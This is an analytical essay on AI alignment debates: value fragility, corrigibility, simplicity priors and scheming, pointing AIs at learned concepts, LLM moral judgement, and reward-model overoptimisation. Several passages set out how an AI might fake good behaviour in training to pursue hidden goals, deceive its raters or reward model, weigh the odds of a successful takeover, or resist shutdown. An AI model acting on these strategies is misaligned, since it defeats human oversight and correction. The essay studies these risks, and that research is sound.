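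A later review of her essay suggested why the discussion had been so inconclusive. The reviewer argued that fragility measures how sensitive the final outcome is to a change at the start, such as a different goal for an AI, when the rest of the situation stays the same. Someone who expects a single AI to maximise a fixed utility function will say that value is fragile, while someone who expects many AIs, and institutions that keep correcting them, will say that it isn't, even if they agree about human values.

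### Joy and novelty

Fragility also depends on whether one value can make up for the lack of another. Suppose 100 units of resources are split evenly between joy (x) and novelty (y), and an AI that optimises only for joy moves as many units from novelty to joy as its power allows. The table gives the true value of the results under two assumptions about what people want.

| Joy (x) | Novelty (y) | True value if it is √(xy) | True value if it is ln(1+x) + ln(1+y) |
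|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 40 | 49.0 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 6.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |

If true value is the square root of xy, joy is worthless without novelty. A weak AI that can move only 10 units leaves people with about 2% less than the best possible value, so its mistaken goal looks almost harmless. An AI that can move everything destroys all the value, and most of the loss comes from the last few units. If true value is the sum of the logarithms, joy still has value without novelty, and people keep nearly three fifths of the best possible value even when the AI leaves no novelty. If true value is x + y, they lose nothing.

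The AI makes the same mistake in every case, and each formula gives joy and novelty equal weight. The formulas differ in whether joy can replace novelty. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay relies on cases like the square root. This is plausible for consciousness, since it is hard to see what good friendship or discovery would be in a universe where nobody experiences anything. It is more doubtful for boredom, because many people would consider an endlessly repeated happy day a terrible waste of the future but not as bad as an empty universe.

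The example also bears on whether a human value might survive if an AI gives it a small weight. Carlsmith allowed for this possibility in 2025, when he made an exception for AIs that put "non-trivial weight" on exactly the right values. Suppose the AI gives novelty a weight of 1%. If it maximises 0.99x + 0.01y, where x is joy and y is novelty, it still puts all 100 units into joy, because each unit counts for more there. If it maximises x^0.99 · y^0.01, it puts one unit into novelty, and by the square-root standard people keep a fifth of the best possible value. A small weight therefore helps only if further progress on the AI's main goal can't fully make up for losing what people want, or if that goal is nearly satisfied, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for.

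Designers who don't know the right formula may still know something about its shape. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argued that people fear these extreme results because they implicitly know something important about their values that they haven't put into the reward function. Here, that would be that no amount of joy makes up for having no novelty. An AI that knew this would have a reason not to reduce novelty to zero, even if it didn't know how much novelty people want.

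### Other people's values

If extreme optimisation makes slightly different values lead to very different outcomes, it ought to do the same with the values of different people. Carlsmith pointed out that the extremal Goodhart argument, as usually stated, sets no lower limit on how different two sets of values must be for this to happen. Some of his friends would accept a future of one perfect experience repeated forever, or of happiness inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky considered worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, share much with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

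Carlsmith took the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A person who took it seriously enough could not trust anyone else with the future, or even himself after reading a book or falling in love, because his values might have shifted slightly. Carlsmith stressed that this was not Yudkowsky's view.

One reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith considered this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody had defended. In 2025 he gave a better reply, that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another. But then proponents have to say how much difference is too much, and he wasn't sure that the personas of current AIs lie very far outside the human range. He also thought that a great many people, given absolute power, would produce something much better than paperclips. If he is right, it doesn't follow from the general argument alone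 that every small difference in values is ruinous.

Carlsmith thought the comparison with people also suggested that much of the danger lies in the idea of any single agent ruling the universe. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. But he warned that a world with many competing AIs would not necessarily be safe, since people would gain little if an AI that wants staples and another that wants drawing pins divided the universe between them.

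### Takeover with and without fragility

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith argued that fragility is less relevant than it seems to whether an AI would seize power. An AI that could take over easily and by many different routes might do so even if it thought a future run by people would be 99% as good as its own ideal, because it could gain the last 1%. An AI with perfect values might also take over, for everyone's benefit. In such cases, fragility mainly affects what the world would be like after a takeover.

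Fragility matters more when a takeover might fail. Suppose an AI values its ideal future at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If it values a future run by people at 99, it has a reason to try only when its chance of success is above 99%. But fragility applies in both directions, so an AI with slightly different values might find an optimised human future almost worthless. If it values that future at 1, any chance of success above 1% is enough. Carlsmith thought people could reduce this danger by credibly committing to share power, so that AIs would have less to gain from a fight.

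### The "exactly right" premise

In November 2025, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith applied the narrower reading to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reconstructed the book's main argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* roughly as follows:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
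2. What such an AI most wants is a world that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and optimise hard for what it wants.
4. Building superintelligence with current methods would therefore lead to a worthless world.

He thought a more general argument lay behind this one. It replaces "strange" in the first step with "not exactly right" and assumes the fragility thesis, which says that if an AI's motives aren't exactly right, the world it most wants would be worthless. Carlsmith granted, for the purposes of the essay, that the thesis holds for an AI that chooses its actions by their long-term results and pursues those results extremely hard. He also thought that current methods probably can't get such an AI's values exactly right. It follows that nobody should use those methods to build a sovereign AI, but he didn't think anyone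 needed to build one.

Yudkowsky would object to part of this reconstruction, since he doesn't expect an AI to get only one value wrong. He predicts, in a comment that Carlsmith quotes, that an AI will roughly learn some of the right terms in the situations it meets in training, but that those terms will reach their maximum somewhere its makers never wanted. He therefore still relies on the extremal Goodhart argument, which requires an AI that searches for a maximum.

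### Filters and targets

Carlsmith would rather build something like a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and doesn't try to seize power. He argued that the motives this requires are mainly about actions. For example, someone with a strict rule against lying won't tell a lie now, even if being honest will lead them to tell five lies later. The rule removes some options, and they choose among the rest for other reasons, without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world or find the most honest statement possible.

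Carlsmith compared rejecting a forbidden action with recognising cats. An image classifier's idea of a cat may differ somewhat from a human's, so that specially altered pictures fool it but not people. It can still sort nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, including kinds it never saw in training. Producing the most cat-like image possible is a much harder test of the same idea. Carlsmith thinks rejecting a forbidden action is more like sorting photographs than producing that image.

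Suppose one AI is safe partly because it cares about honesty, and another cares instead about "schmonesty", an invented concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some unusual cases. The second AI is harder to predict, but it is dangerous only if, in a situation where it could do great harm, schmonesty differs from honesty and permits that harm. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about a far-fetched case without either being likely to commit fraud.

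Carlsmith gave another reason to think that such motives tolerate error. Even if the second AI searched for the most schmonest action available, that action might be bizarre, but there is no particular reason to expect a bid for power. An AI pursuing a long-term outcome does have a reason to seek power, since power is useful for almost any outcome.

### Why a corrigible AI might fail too

As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is a better aim for now than a sovereign one, but they expect that attempt to fail as well. Carlsmith conceded much of the case for this. People will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and any rule against seizing power would get in the way of that work. An AI that may not lie could look for a way to take over without lying. Designers would also have to decide how much weight to give such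 a rule. The AI will break a rule with too little weight when enough is at stake. An absolute rule against lying may make the AI obsess over the tiny chance that something it says could count as a lie, and the AI might also build another AI that lacks the rule.

Carlsmith answered that these problems would arise even if an AI understood honesty exactly as people do, so they don't show that inexact values are fatal. He is correct, but the problems still weaken his comparison with cat photographs. An AI that badly wants some result has a reason to look for gaps in the rule that restrains it, whereas nobody is searching for a way around the cat classifier. Carlsmith admitted in a footnote that small errors in a rule are bad when people rely on the rule to restrain an AI's pursuit of something else. He hoped to avoid this by building AIs that pursue long-term results only because someone told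 them to. If such an AI misunderstood its instructions in a strange situation, it might also stop pursuing the result effectively, which would make it less useful but not dangerous.

One reader replied that corrigibility originally meant an AI without this internal conflict. The reader expected current training to produce an AI that plans for results, with the rules as an outer shell around that planning. Such an AI might treat a human's order to stop as one more obstacle to finishing the task.

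Carlsmith also accepted that an AI might behave well in tests because it was waiting for an opportunity, and that even an honest AI might change when it first had a real chance to seize power. But he objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had mostly shown that an AI's good behaviour will not extend perfectly to every situation. They would need to show that motives slightly different from safe ones, and indistinguishable from them in training, probably lead to a catastrophic bid for power in the situations an AI will actually face. He called this claim "the fragility of corrigibility" and said he had not seen arguments for it like those for the fragility of value.

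The lack of such arguments isn't evidence that corrigibility is robust, and Carlsmith didn't treat it as evidence. His optimism was mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still restrict in other ways and could use for research on safer methods. He thought relying on strange and poorly understood motives to restrain an AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, and he wanted the intermediate AIs to help find an alternative before anyone had to try it.

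## Is it easier to point an AI at values that it already represents?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody would have to list human preferences if they could point an AI at a concept it already has, but they don't think this makes the rest of the problem easy. Optimists think it removes a large part of the difficulty. Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a goal to be simple.

### A page number instead of a recipe

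Kolmogorov complexity measures how long a description has to be for a reader who starts with nothing. A reader who already knows something relevant may need a much shorter one. A recipe for fish stew might run to 2,000 characters, but someone who owns the cookbook it comes from needs only the page number. For a goal g and an AI's world model w, mathematicians write the length of this shorter description as K(g | w), the length of the shortest program that produces g given w as input.

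Human values could therefore take a lot of information to describe from scratch but only a little to describe to an AI that has learned about people. If the AI's world model contains a million concepts, 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out any one of them, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Yudkowsky used 13,333 bits as a stand-in for the information needed to grant wishes safely. The optimists think an AI learns nearly all of that from text as ordinary knowledge, so its makers have to supply only the last 20 bits.

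In the 2023 discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger wrote that people teach an AI about the economy by giving it the ability to reason and some basic knowledge, rather than a long list of facts, and it works out the rest. He thought that no such shortcut exists for getting an AI to value some complicated state of the economy, because reasoning well doesn't lead to valuing anything in particular. The complexity of a goal would then multiply the difficulty of instilling it. But if an AI can be pointed at values it already represents, there is a shortcut, since the AI works out the complicated part and its makers only have to connect the result to its motives.

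One proposal for making that connection applies to an AI with a "critic", a component that scores how good a situation is. Developers would get the trained AI to think about human flourishing, then set the critic to give its highest score to whatever the AI has in mind at that moment. This would spare them from defining flourishing, but they would need to know that the AI was thinking about flourishing itself and not about what people write when asked about it.

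The 20 bits measure only the length of the pointer, not how hard it is to find the right concept among a million. Suppose developers want an AI to give people choices and not force them into things. People would count psychological manipulation as force even if it consisted only of text. A capable AI may well have this concept of force, but it may also have several others that agree with it on most examples and differ in cases that matter. The developers may find all of them hard to interpret.

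### Phoning a stranger

Bensinger compared a program that asks GPT-4 what is good with a program that dials a random phone number. He added that calling a moral philosopher, or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, would not solve part of the problem either.

One commenter called this a bad analogy, because phoning a person fails mainly when the person is less intelligent than the AI calling, and pointed out that Yudkowsky sees a real chance of a good outcome from making humans much more intelligent. Another thought a language model inside the AI would be less like a stranger and more like someone as clever as the caller, connected directly to the caller's brain and sharing the same train of thought. A person on the phone lacks the context of the decision, couldn't take it all in, and is too slow to consult every time, but a model that is part of the system has none of these limits.

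These replies explain why the advice would be better, but they don't by themselves give the AI a reason to take it. The more important difference is that training can make an AI's choices depend on anything the network represents, and the network doesn't represent the contents of a stranger's mind. Developers already do something similar when building a reward model. In the recipe that one participant quoted, they take a trained language model and add a new output layer that produces the score. The reward model therefore starts with everything the language model has learned about people, and the new layer is tiny compared with the rest of the network.

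A reward model is still a separate judge, and an AI could try to fool it. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an October 2023 dialogue by the writer Zack Davis, a pessimist called Doomimir argues with an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir says that a sufficiently good planner will learn to deceive the people who rate its plans, and that if a language model replaces them, the planner will learn to deceive the model instead. This is a good objection to leaving a judge in charge of a more capable AI. An AI that had the judge's concept as its own goal would have no reason to deceive anyone about it. But developers currently use the judge to try to instil that goal, so the deception could begin before they succeed.

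### Wrong goals get shorter too

In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that a better world model makes it easier to point to human values. He added that it also makes it easier to point to everything else in the world model, including goals that nobody wants the AI to have. If training tends to produce the simplest AI that fits the data, which goal the AI learns depends on how long the pointer to the right goal is compared with the pointers to wrong ones.

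Suppose that pointing to "what people value" in an AI's world model takes 20 bits, and pointing to "what raters approve of" takes 17. Suppose also that training follows a simplicity prior, which means that each extra bit halves a goal's probability before any evidence is considered. Approval is then 2³, or 8, times as likely at the start, and if these are the only candidates, the AI gets the right goal one time in nine. With a much cruder world model, the two descriptions might have taken 5,020 and 5,017 bits. The better world model shortens both by 5,000 bits, so the odds against the right goal are exactly the same.

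The example assumes that the gap stays the same while both descriptions shrink, but Hubinger said only that it doesn't necessarily change. An AI that understands little about people might still represent a button press easily. If "the button gets pressed" takes 20 bits and "what people value" takes 5,020, the odds against the right goal are 2^5,000 to 1. Improving the AI's understanding of people until the gap is three bits cuts those odds to 8 to 1. Once every concept has a pointer of at most 20 bits, no single wrong goal's description can be more than 20 bits shorter than the right goal's. Hubinger is right that only the difference counts, but a better world model limits how large the difference can be.

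Training data could overcome a three-bit lead. Three examples would be enough if the wrong goal had only an even chance of matching the label on each. But labels from raters record what the raters approve of, so no label counts against the wrong goal, and a mistaken label counts in its favour. The button presses in Yudkowsky's strawberry example had the same fault.

There may also be many wrong goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal could realise that it should behave well in training, so that it survives with its goal intact and can pursue it later. Bensinger's example was an AI that wants to calculate digits of π and believes that making diamonds, as its programmers intend, will help it do so. Training would penalise it no more than an AI that really wants diamonds. If the right goal and a thousand such wrong goals each had a 20-bit pointer, the wrong goals would together be a thousand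 times as likely as the right one.

A participant called 1a3orn thought this made training sound more passive than it is. Developers choose what to reward, and if an AI has learned not to lie but hasn't learned when lying is acceptable, it will lose reward until it learns the exception. That is a fair answer to Bensinger's claim that acquiring half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the rest. It is weaker for an AI that already behaves perfectly for the wrong reasons, because such an AI makes no mistakes for training to correct.

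Hubinger thought language models had taught people something about the relative complexity of goals. Predicting text may be much easier to point to than human values, so a model trained only to predict might simply have prediction as its goal. He was unsure whether prediction is also easier to point to than a goal that leads to deception.

### How much does a few bits matter?

Carlsmith examined Hubinger's kind of argument in a 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training as part of a plan to get power. He first estimated how many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, a model needs to store a concept. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. But he thought even this overstated how many parameters a simpler goal would save. A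 schemer has to understand honesty anyway, so the only parameters that matter are the extra ones needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal.

It isn't obvious why a more complex concept should be harder to point to once an AI represents it. Carlsmith compared pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. An AI might store its concepts in a numbered list, simplest first, with pleasure at number 15 and wabi-sabi at number 125,355. Pointing to pleasure would then take 4 bits and pointing to wabi-sabi 17. He doubted that networks work like this. If they did, that would be a reason to expect scheming, because almost any of the first hundred concepts might serve as a schemer's goal, while the intended goal could be much further down the list.

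He then tried to estimate how large the advantage could be. Even if a model has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion) that could serve as goals, each can have a different 50-bit label. If the intended goal has a label of roughly average length, and one parameter stores one bit, a schemer needs at most 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how training treats simplicity. If training favours simple goals only because they free up parameters for other uses, a 50-parameter advantage hardly matters. Under the prior in Hubinger's argument, each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability, so a 50-bit advantage makes the schemer's goal about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith explicitly declined to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. He mentioned experiments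 suggesting that randomly initialised networks favour simple functions, but he hadn't looked into them closely. Even if they hold up, they concern the functions that networks compute, and it would take further argument to show that the same bias applies to networks' goals.

Description length also depends on the programming language used. Changing the language can add or remove a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a long description but could easily exceed the three bits that correspond to 8-to-1 odds. Those odds therefore illustrate the logic of Hubinger's reply, but nobody has measured anything like them in a real network.

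Carlsmith also doubted the argument's prediction that an AI trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen, if training selected very strongly for simple long-term goals and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest. People who tell stories about schemers usually give them goals related to their training. But if being prominent in training makes a concept easier to turn into a goal, this also favours the goal that the developers intended.

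Davis's dialogue describes an experiment in which simplicity favoured the result the developers wanted. Researchers trained a small network on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 59. There are 3,481 such problems, and the network was trained on 80% of them. The number of possible ways to answer the other 700 or so, all consistent with its training, has more than 1,200 digits. The network learned a general method and got them right. Simplicia says that training "managed to successfully point to mod-59 arithmetic" and expects larger systems to generalise sensibly for broadly similar reasons.

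This is good evidence against the idea that an AI will do something arbitrary in cases its examples don't cover, which was the worry behind Yudkowsky's count of possible smile classifiers in 2008. It is weaker evidence about human values, because every label in the experiment was correct and no rule such as "whatever the teacher thinks the sum is" fit the labels equally well. Researchers could also check the remaining answers, but nobody has a list of correct answers about what people value.

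### Predicting values and holding them

Hubinger's argument treats an AI's goal as a separate part of the AI that points into its knowledge. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questioned whether anyone knew enough to divide a language model in this way. He asked Yudkowsky why he thought GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not hold them. People often told Turner that current alignment work wasn't real because it didn't get an AI to care about anything. He wanted to know what would make this claim true or false, and what someone could know about a network's inner workings that would lead them to make the claim only if it was true.

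Turner objected to inferring what a network is from how it was trained. A network that learned by predicting text might still choose its answers or want to complete a task. He didn't claim that GPT-4 had human-like motives, though he thought it quite possible. He argued that if developers can make a model flatter people less, that is real evidence of their control over its motivations.

One commenter replied that calling a language model a predictor only means that it outputs probabilities for the next fragment of text. The commenter would readily say that a complete simulation of a human brain had preferences, but doubted that GPT-4 contained anything that could be called preferences. If someone asks it for the recipe for a dangerous chemical, the answer will begin with "Sorry" or "Here", and that word largely determines the rest. The computation that selects the word has to fit into a single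 pass through the network, along with everything needed to understand the question. A person, by contrast, might wonder who was asking, think about the consequences, draft an answer and then reconsider it.

The argument is partly out of date, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and so can decide over many passes. It also sets a stricter condition than the pessimists' case requires, which is only that an AI's choices consistently favour some outcomes over others. Such an AI could have motives much simpler than a person's.

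Another participant doubted that predicting and fulfilling preferences are separate in GPT-4, which is useful because it does both at once. Children may acquire morals in a similar way, by learning to predict how others will react and then letting those predictions guide what they do. If so, going from knowing values to caring about them may be easier than Yudkowsky thinks, at least for a mind that learns as children do.

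In the dialogue, Doomimir answers by imagining a captured alien who has to act in a play. If she were intelligent, she could learn every line of an obedient character, and nobody could tell from the script whether she planned to rebel after the show. Simplicia replies that the alien had her own goals before she got the script, and learns her lines to avoid punishment. A language model starts with random numbers and acquires whatever goals it has while learning its lines. This makes a hidden motive less likely at the start of training, but a model could still acquire one during training.

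Turner's question is also a problem for optimists, because a model that holds human values and one that predicts them for some other purpose can give the same answers. Good answers alone therefore don't show that a model holds those values.

### Is the right concept there to be pointed at?

The optimists' argument also assumes that an AI's concept matches the human one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, questioned this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagined an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One of these worlds contains a quiet genocide in a country that few people pay attention to. He can't inspect a whole world, so unless the AI already rates the genocide as important enough to show him, he will rank that world about as highly as the same world without it, even though he would much prefer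 the world without it.

His explanation is that people's values are mostly about things they don't observe directly, such as whether a friend is really happy or whether strangers are suffering. Statisticians call these latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model includes to explain observed data. An AI that optimises for people's rankings will optimise for their estimates of these things. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* summarises the result as an AI that treats suffering as acceptable as long as no human can see it.

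A person's latent variables also belong to that person's model of the world, and the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. For example, a family might care above all that its ancestors' spirits are at peace. An AI with a better understanding of physics can predict everything the family will say and do, but its model contains no spirits for it to make peaceful. It would have to work out what the family would want if they saw the world as the AI does, and there may be several answers.

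Language models make part of this problem less severe. They learn from what people write, so they acquire human concepts, including mistaken ones, whether or not those concepts best describe the physical world. More powerful systems may not. According to someone who had discussed it with him, Hubinger considered an extreme case in which training finds the simplest possible network, which might contain little more than a model of physics and work everything else out as it runs. Such a network would have no ready-made concept of human values for a short pointer to refer to. The genocide example is a problem even for language models, because the AI may represent genocide perfectly well and still learn from the rankings to care only about what the judge sees.

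Yudkowsky's complaint that people don't have preferences such as corrigibility is less of a problem for pointing, because the AI needs only the idea of corrigibility, which people do write about. A rare concept may need a longer pointer than a common one, but 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of a million concepts. Rarity is more of a problem if the AI has several vague ideas of corrigibility, each from a different debate, and nobody can tell which one training has picked out.

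Davis opened his dialogue with a conversation in which GPT-4, playing an obedient assistant, agrees to let a user shut it down and change its goals. Given other instructions, it objects, and gives the reasons Yudkowsky would expect. GPT-4 evidently has some grasp of both attitudes. One reader replied, under *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, that the example confuses a symbol with the thing it stands for. The user in the conversation only writes about shutting the AI down, and a real user would presumably press a button to clear the conversation, whatever the model said. Simplicia suggests connecting the model's answer to a command that really switches it off. This would make the example more realistic, but it would still leave open whether a model that agreed had acquired a preference for allowing shutdown or was playing a part.

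### Pointing in plain English

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution for its Claude models, which tries to point an AI at values by describing them in prose. It sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, explains why, and generally relies more on Claude's judgement than on strict rules. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, without technical definitions. Such instructions would have been useless for the programs of 2008, and they can work now only because the model already represents what people mean by these words.

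Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and uses it to produce and rank example answers. The text can therefore express a difference that a thumbs-up cannot, between being good and merely seeming good to a rater. But training rewards answers that some judge considers faithful to the text, and the goal of satisfying that judge also fits all the rewards. Hubinger's question about relative simplicity applies to that goal as much as it did to winning human raters' approval. Anthropic allows for such a failure in the constitution, where it asks Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight because imperfect training may have given a model bad values without the model being aware of it.

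People disagree about whether work of this kind addresses the main problem. In the comments under *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, the essay's author had the impression that most people who work on language models see constitutions and similar methods as what progress on alignment looks like. A commenter thought that most people who are seriously worried about misalignment expect it to arise naturally and to be at least moderately hard to prevent.

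Steven Byrnes, who studies how one might align an AI that learns as the human brain does, is much less hopeful about goals written in prose. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that he doesn't know how to give such an AI a complicated motive, such as doing what an idealised version of humanity would want. He has ideas for simpler targets, which would have to be something like a single concept, a concrete thing, a result that someone can check immediately, or people's feelings. But a simple target is dangerous if the AI pursues it ruthlessly. An AI whose goal is to please people with its answers in the short term will try to convince them, whether or not the answers are right. If its goal is to please them in the long term, it has a reason to take over and brainwash them.

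Byrnes is writing about a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist, one that would ruthlessly optimise something close to a reward function written by programmers. His doubts don't apply directly to Claude, because its constitution describes a character rather than an outcome to maximise. His own proposal has something in common with the constitution. He wants an AI to be honest and helpful and to take pride in those traits, and he hopes to achieve this by imitating the human drive to win the approval of people one admires. He worries that the traits might not last if the AI became much more powerful. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, but an AI that was certain nobody could catch it might have no such shame to hold it back.

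## Is a model's moral judgement good enough to be optimised?

Pointing an AI at a concept it already has helps only if the concept is good enough for what the AI will do with it. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, which Soares thought was the wrong one for a concept that a superintelligence would optimise.

### Answering dilemmas and choosing futures

In their 2023 exchange, Soares gave the example of a woman in labour who needs to get to hospital when the car has a flat tyre. GPT-4 can work out that someone should call an ambulance. Soares thought this ability had little to do with the hard part of specifying values, which was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". A concept is robust in this sense if it still picks out good futures when something very powerful searches for the future that fits it best.

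Soares imagined a civilisation of people running as computer simulations, which might eventually produce a glorious future. They would need to do a great deal of work to decide what that future should be, and he thought the answers they would give to moral dilemmas today contained very little of that work. He wasn't asking for an AI with better ethical judgement than any human.

Barnett replied that this underestimated GPT-4, and that anyone who talks to it at length can see that it understands much subtler moral questions. He claimed that it could already identify such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people can, and asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028.

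Soares suggested training a model only on data from before 1990, then asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted the experiment would only loosely test the ability he had in mind. It would also be a hard test, since very few people had such ideas before 1990.

In his more important argument, Soares compared two instructions that people could give a superintelligence. One was to do whatever a careful person would think worth doing after long reflection. The other was to do whatever a language model's idea of a person would think worth doing. Both would get Alice to hospital, but Soares expected the second to lead to a much worse future, because subtle flaws in the model's idea of how people do philosophy would "compound into big differences in ultimate ends".

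Suppose reflection takes 500 steps, each building on the last, and at each step the model has a 99% chance of reasoning as people would. The chance that it never departs from their reasoning is less than 1%. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but people also make mistakes when they reflect, and they sometimes notice and go back. The strength of Soares's argument depends on whether a model's errors persist or further reflection tends to remove them, and he didn't give a reason to expect either.

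The two men also had different uses in mind. Soares wanted a description that a superintelligence could safely maximise, while Barnett planned to use a model's verdicts as rewards for training AIs of about human ability. A description might be good enough for Barnett's purpose without meeting Soares's standard.

### Smiles under pressure

Bensinger's reading of the smiling-faces example supports Soares. Yudkowsky had retold the example in a talk. In his version, the AI becomes more capable and offers to inject people with heroin to make them smile. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, so it considers making people's brains produce their own opiates. By this point it understands the programmers well enough to know they would change its goal if they found out, so it behaves reassuringly.

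Bensinger said the AI's command of language was irrelevant. He thought goals that seem good when an AI pursues them weakly tend to fail when it pursues them very hard. Yudkowsky used smiles as his example because anyone can see how such a simple goal fails. Bensinger believed that far more complicated goals usually fail too, but in ways that are harder to foresee.

If this is right, the subtlety of GPT-4's judgement is less reassuring than it seems, because the failures of a detailed goal might just be harder to notice. But Yudkowsky picked smiles because they are simple, so his story about them can't show that detailed goals fail. Researchers have since gathered evidence on how well models judge ordinary cases, and on what happens when another system optimises for high ratings from a learned judge.

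### How well models judge ordinary cases

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). It uses MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written marking schemes of 10 to 30 criteria each. MoReBench's creators had asked models to discuss the dilemmas and found that even the best fell well short of full marks. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the marking schemes, as the philosophers had done.

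On 100 dilemmas, the schemes by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers included. The same models' discussions of these dilemmas scored only 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models' discussions from 70.9 to 89.3.

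These results suggest that models can list most of the considerations a philosopher would raise, but the evidence has weaknesses. Another language model marked the responses, and GPT-5.4, one of the models being scored, proposed the rewritten criteria. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' content, so the test may not distinguish a good moral judge from a mediocre one. Listing the relevant considerations is also easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their test and still fail in a messier situation, where it has to identify what matters on its own.

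*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared models with human annotators on 500 items from five areas of morality. The models often gave the same verdict as most annotators, but for different reasons. Models and annotators differed in how much attention they gave to harm, respect, promises, justice, what people deserve and whether someone has an excuse.

Differences in the reasons behind moral verdicts matter more when something optimises for those verdicts. Suppose two people both condemn breaking a promise to visit a sick friend, one because the friend would be sad and the other because a promise is a promise. They will disagree once someone can break the promise without making anyone sad, and a powerful optimiser is good at finding such cases. However, a model's stated reasons, like a person's, may not be what produced the verdict.

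It isn't clear that more capable models judge more like people. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models from most major developers with a nationally representative sample of people, using a survey based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations. The models differed from the human sample, and more capable models differed more. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested models' attitudes to utilitarian dilemmas. Most models strongly rejected harming some people for the greater good and strongly endorsed equal concern for everyone, a combination that matched neither ordinary people nor any moral theory. But the larger models were closer to ordinary people. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

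A model can also agree with the majority but favour its verdict more consistently than people do. The Moral Machine study asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models have much the same preferences as people overall but express them almost without exception, while people's answers are more mixed. If 60% of people would spare one group and a model always does, the model agrees with the majority every time, but its answers don't show that the choice was close. An optimiser needs that information when it has to trade one good thing against another.

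*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people considered a model's moral advice comparable to or better than a professional ethicist's. The study measured how good the advice seemed to people, and an AI that optimised for this might neglect whether its advice was actually good.

Models' verdicts are also unstable. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The 2025 review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did substantially worse on a test of moral reasoning when researchers changed the language or the wording. It also cites several studies in which models departed from the moral preferences of people in different cultures.

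Irrelevant details sway people too, so a model's sensitivity to them doesn't refute Barnett's comparison with an ordinary person. It is a bigger problem when the model's verdicts serve as a reward. If the wording of a case can change the verdict, it may be easier for an AI to improve the wording than the outcome.

### Pushing against a learned judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises hard for high scores from a learned judge. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used about 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers to train "proxy" reward models with between three million and three billion parameters.

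They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. As the optimisation got stronger, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers fitted these formulas to the gold score:

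Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

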